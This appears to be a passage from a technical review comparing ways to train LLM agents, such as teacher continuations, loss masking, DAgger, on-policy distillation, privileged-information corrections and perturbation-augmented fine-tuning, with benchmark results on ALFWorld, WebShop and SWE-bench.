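Comparing the scores in the table with published ones would be misleading. SWE-smith-LM-32B, which was trained on 5,016 demonstrations, has a published score of 40.2%, about the same as the best agent in the table, but it scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues ran it in their own setup.

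They also report that later takeovers help more, but their evidence is weak. Agents trained on takeovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 scored 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%, differences well within the noise.

### Why some successful runs do harm

The gain from teacher completion depended on two ways of cleaning the data. One is masking, which leaves the student's turns in the context but out of the loss. If the teacher takes over at turn $k$ and the run ends at turn $T$, the loss for the run is

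$$L = -\sum_{t=k}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Without masking, the sum starts at turn 1. In the run where the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the teacher fixed it, the student would learn to reproduce its own failed search. Filtering for successful runs can't prevent this, because the teacher's fix made the run succeed.

For the 32B student, removing the mask lowered the score from 40.0% to 31.8%, which is hardly better than no additional training. The judge model also classified 47.0% of the failed patches as not following the instructions, compared with 24.2% with masking. At 7B, however, the student scored 17% on the smaller SWE-bench Lite with or without masking. Training on the student's own complete runs also had little effect at 7B but severely reduced performance at 32B. Lauffer and colleagues don't explain why the results differ by model size.

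The other cleaning step removes runs in which the agent issues the same action with the same arguments three times in a row, or a file-reading command at least 20 times in a row. Some of these runs pass the tests because the task is easy enough to solve even after such a loop. But they contain long sequences of nearly identical actions, each of which pushes the weights in the same direction during training.

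Training on a small number of these runs lowered scores considerably. At 32B, the filter removed only 45 runs, or 3.6% of the total, but the score was 40.0% with the filter and 36.4% without it. At 7B, the filter removed 8.5% of the runs, and without it the student scored 11%, below its 13.3% before the additional training.

### A few teacher turns instead of a full run

Long completions require a lot of teacher output, and their later turns contain states that the teacher's actions led to and the student may never reach. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* tested teacher continuations that stop after a few turns, without filtering them for success. The researchers let a student finish a run, picked one of its turns at random, and had the teacher continue from there. They measured teacher use by everything the teacher generated, including runs that a filter would discard.

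The comparison below is with the best agent trained only on full demonstrations. For each benchmark, the comparison uses the shortest continuation that met the researchers' accuracy targets.

| Benchmark | Teacher's turns | Gain in points (95% interval) | Teacher cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several searches) | up to 2 | 0.50 (0.14 to 0.86) | 20.4% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-Dev (command-line tasks) | up to 3 | 5.43 (0.43 to 10.41) | 82.7% |
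| ALFWorld | to the end | 1.12 (−1.49 to 3.82) | 4.9% |

The reduction in demonstrations is more convincing than the gains in accuracy. The gain on HotpotQA is tiny, and the gain on ALFWorld could be zero. The intervals account for the choice of test tasks but not for variation between training runs. On the command-line tasks, according to the conference abstract, the method matched an agent trained with ten times as many demonstrations plus reinforcement learning.

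One teacher turn is usually too few. On the command-line tasks, continuing for three turns instead of one added 7.8 points and raised the total teacher cost by only 11%. Later turns are cheap because providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for cached input. The teacher has to read the whole record when it takes over, but most of that text is cached by its next turn.

For example, suppose the record has 20,000 tokens, the teacher writes 500 per turn, and each reply from the environment adds another 500. If an uncached input token costs 1 unit, a cached one 0.1 and an output token 5, the first three turns cost 22,500, 5,500 and 5,600 units, so all three together cost about 1.5 times as much as the first alone.

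The best number of turns for the teacher to take depends on the environment. In ALFWorld, where a search through drawers can easily take more than three turns, stopping the teacher after three turns scored 3.8 points lower than letting it finish. Stopping after five scored 1.8 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

Filtering for success had no clear effect on accuracy. Having the teacher continue only the student's failed runs cut the teacher's cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld. With the best truncation, accuracy stayed within 0.14 points of that from unfiltered full continuations.

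This is consistent with Lauffer and colleagues' finding that filters matter. A teacher that acts for only three turns can't read files 20 times in a row, so short continuations exclude the worst loops even without a filter.

### On-policy distillation

In the version of on-policy distillation that Li and colleagues describe, each action $a$ that the student takes from a state $s$ in its own runs has the weight

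$$w(s,a) = \log\pi_e(a \mid s) - \log\pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_e$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. If the student gives a repeated `take` a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the weight is −2.3 and training makes the command less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the weight is +0.47 and training makes it more likely.

This covers the student's states fully, but the student learns only from actions it tries. A negative weight on `take` makes that command less likely, but the student doesn't learn that `open drawer 1` is the right one. A weak student may also spend most of its early runs in states from which even the teacher could achieve little. DAgger avoids both problems by supplying the teacher's action and letting the teacher take some of the steps.

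The results fit this account. After about 3,000 training samples, the DAgger agent in Li and colleagues' study solved 20 of the 100 tasks, compared with 13 for on-policy distillation. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, an ALFWorld student that started at 71.5% on unseen rooms reached 77.2% with three-turn continuations, which took 0.67 hours on an H100 chip. On-policy distillation reached 72.2% in about the same time and never exceeded 72.9%, even after 9.9 hours. The continuation method also added some new demonstrations, so the difference isn't entirely due to the continuations.

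### Teachers with hidden information

A teacher that does well from the start of a task may still not know how to recover from a student's mistakes. LEAP, the method in *Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025), helps the teacher by giving it information that the student can't see. In ALFWorld, the teacher, GPT-4o, received a list of the important objects, their locations and a good sequence of actions. It then read the student's failed runs and rewrote the reasoning and action at steps that needed correction. The student, Llama-3-8B, trained on these corrections together with its original demonstrations.

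One round raised the student's success rate in unseen rooms from 65.7% to 91.0%. GPT-4o without the hidden information also scored 65.7%. The student's success rate fell to 83.6% after a second round and rose to 91.8% after a third, so a developer should test the student from each round instead of assuming that the latest is the best.

Their controls show what produced the gain:

| Teacher's contribution | Success after training |
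|---|---|
| Full demonstrations, with hidden information | 42.5% |
| Corrections, without hidden information | 73.1% |
| Corrections that use hidden information without revealing it | 91.0% |
| Corrections that reveal hidden information | 5.2% |

Training on the informed teacher's demonstrations gave the worst results of the methods that kept the information hidden, because the demonstrations contain very little searching. When the student succeeded, it took only 8.4 actions on average, but it often imagined objects or kept revisiting the same place. This failure is consistent with self-delusion, although a lack of examples of recovery could also explain it.

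The corrections that reveal information fail for a related reason. In one, the teacher tells the student to "head straight to stoveburner 4 as it contains the kettle". Nothing in the student's record shows where the kettle is, so the student learns to state locations without evidence. The successful teacher instead wrote that kettles are more common on countertops and in cabinets than in drawers, which a student can use in other rooms.

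Choudhury and Sodhi express the trade-off as a bound. Let $V$ be the expected total reward of a run with $T$ steps. The best student from the training rounds satisfies

$$\frac{V(\pi)}{T} \ge \frac{V(\pi^E)}{T} - H\,(\varepsilon+\gamma),$$

where $\pi^E$ is the informed teacher, $H$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher then takes over, and $\gamma$ is the error left over from training. The gap $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the teacher's choices and the closest match that a student could make from its record alone. More hidden information improves the teacher and usually makes mistakes easier to repair, but it also widens $\varepsilon$.

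A strong teacher isn't always necessary. When a copy of the student with access to the hidden information wrote the corrections, ALFWorld success rose to 82.1% after one round and 91.8% after two. In WebShop, where the hidden information is less useful, the same approach raised the score only from 29.4 to 39.8, while using GPT-4o as the teacher raised it to 61.8.

### Learning without a teacher

Zhang and colleagues use the results of the student's own actions as training data, an approach they call early experience. In each demonstrated state, the student proposes several alternatives to the expert's action. The environment carries out each one and returns the resulting state. The method doesn't use a teacher or reward to evaluate these resulting states.

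The student can learn from these results in two ways. In implicit world modelling, it first learns to predict the next state $s'$ after each alternative action $a'$, using the loss

$$L = -\sum \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a'),$$

and then trains on the demonstrations as usual. In self-reflection, the model compares the results of its own action and the expert's, writes an explanation of why the expert's was better, and learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

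Both ways improved on plain imitation in all 24 combinations of three models and eight benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Test | Plain imitation | Implicit world modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar conditions | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar conditions | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
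| Tool calling with missing tools, missing arguments or long records | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 |

The explanations helped only when they were based on results the environment had returned. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing the results of alternative actions, success fell to 74.2% on ALFWorld and 25.0% on WebShop, both below plain imitation.

Early experience goes only one step beyond the demonstrations, and it doesn't train the student to act from there. A student may learn that `take mug 2` returns "Nothing happens" when there is no second mug, but it is still trained to take only the expert's actions in the expert's states. It gets no example of opening a drawer after the failure. The large gain in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms suggests that knowing how the environment responds helps anyway. The gain for missing tools and arguments was small with this model, though the 3-billion-parameter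 model improved from 5.3% to 13.8% with self-reflection.

Reinforcement learning lets the student act from every state it reaches, but it needs a reward that varies between attempts. A common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and learns from the differences. If the student has a 2% chance of success on a task and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 85% of the time, which leaves no differences to learn from. Li and colleagues' untrained 8B model solved only 2% of held-out training tasks, so they used a selection of moderately difficult tasks for GRPO.

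If the student already succeeds sometimes, reinforcement learning can match the teacher-based methods at a higher cost. On HotpotQA, a student trained on one-turn continuations answered 50.4% of questions correctly at a cost equivalent to 0.37 hours on an eight-chip machine, including the teacher's fees. Two forms of reinforcement learning passed that score after 1.67 and 2.09 hours. Developers can also combine the methods. In ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task, Zhang and colleagues got higher final scores when reinforcement learning started from early experience rather than plain imitation.

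### Training on interventions

To prepare an agent for interventions as well, Lv and colleagues edited their demonstrations to include disturbances, a method they call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning. About 30% of the training data contained one of three changes:

- An unexpected reply, such as a notice that a value is out of date, followed by an action that deals with it.
- A fatal error with no alternative tool, followed by a refusal to answer.
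- Reworded tool names and descriptions.

They then ran the hardest test from each of their four groups. The first three columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the score on the unchanged test. The last column shows the share of unsolvable tasks that the agent correctly refused.

| Disturbances in training | Familiar tool name with a new meaning | Reply redirects to another tool | Order of tools reversed | Unsolvable tasks refused |
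|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |
| Unexpected replies only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Reworded tools only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |

With all three disturbances, supervised fine-tuning avoided most of the losses without a teacher in the loop or a reward. Disturbing 20% or 40% of the data gave only slightly worse results than disturbing 30%. The agent kept most of its accuracy on the solvable tests, so it hadn't learned to refuse everything.

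Changes in accuracy can still mislead. After 200 training steps, the agent trained on disturbances scored 28.6 points above its reference in the first test, while the ordinary agent lost 67.7 points. The ordinary agent's score without the intervention was therefore at least 67.7%. If that score was the reference for both agents, the agent trained on disturbances solved more than 96% of the tasks. If Lv and colleagues instead compared that agent with its own score without the intervention, that score was at most 71.4%. An agent can lose little accuracy and still have a mediocre score, so a developer should look at the absolute scores with and without the intervention.

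### Kinds of intervention missing from training

Agents trained on a single kind of disturbance show how far the benefit carries over to other kinds. Their results on the matching tests are the least informative, because an agent that passes them has learned to handle a kind of change it met in training. Lv and colleagues generated the disturbances without reference to the tests, but they give redirection to another tool as an example of an unexpected reply, and the refusal test uses the same kind of fatal error as the training data.

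Transfer to other kinds of shift was uneven. Training with reworded tool descriptions recovered 17 of the 28 points lost when the order of the tools was reversed, although no training example reversed it. This may be because both rewording and reordering require the agent to read the current tool descriptions. Training on unexpected replies recovered 20 of the 50 points lost to a misleading tool name but only 1 of the 28 lost to the reversed order. Refusal did not transfer, since agents that had never seen a refusal in training refused only about 2% of unsolvable tasks, even if they had learned to handle other errors.

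This resembles the results with renamed commands, where varied prompts helped the agent read new names but not calculate with unfamiliar card values. Training on one intervention seems to help with another when both require the same skill, such as reading a description. A developer can't assume that an agent trained on timeouts will handle a moved object or a changed goal.

The agent's own errors provide some of the missing practice. A student that tries to pick up an object with its hands full gets the same "Nothing happens" reply as one whose mug has moved, so data from its own runs may contain that reply. But a student with full hands should put something down, while one whose mug has moved should search for it. More of the student's ordinary runs would teach only the first response.

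Lv and colleagues disturbed expert runs, while the other studies collected the student's runs in undisturbed environments. The obvious next step is to disturb the student's runs. For example, a developer could move the mug during some of the student's training runs, let the student react, and then have a teacher continue for about five turns. The loss should cover only the teacher's turns. If the teacher knows where the mug went, its corrections should recommend looking at the table again and then opening the nearby drawers, without revealing the location.

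To test whether such training teaches a general skill, the developer has to hold out some kinds of intervention. For example, one student could train on moved objects and failed tools, then be tested on renamed commands and a changed goal. Comparing it with a second student, trained on the same number of teacher continuations from undisturbed runs, would show how much of any improvement came from the interventions.
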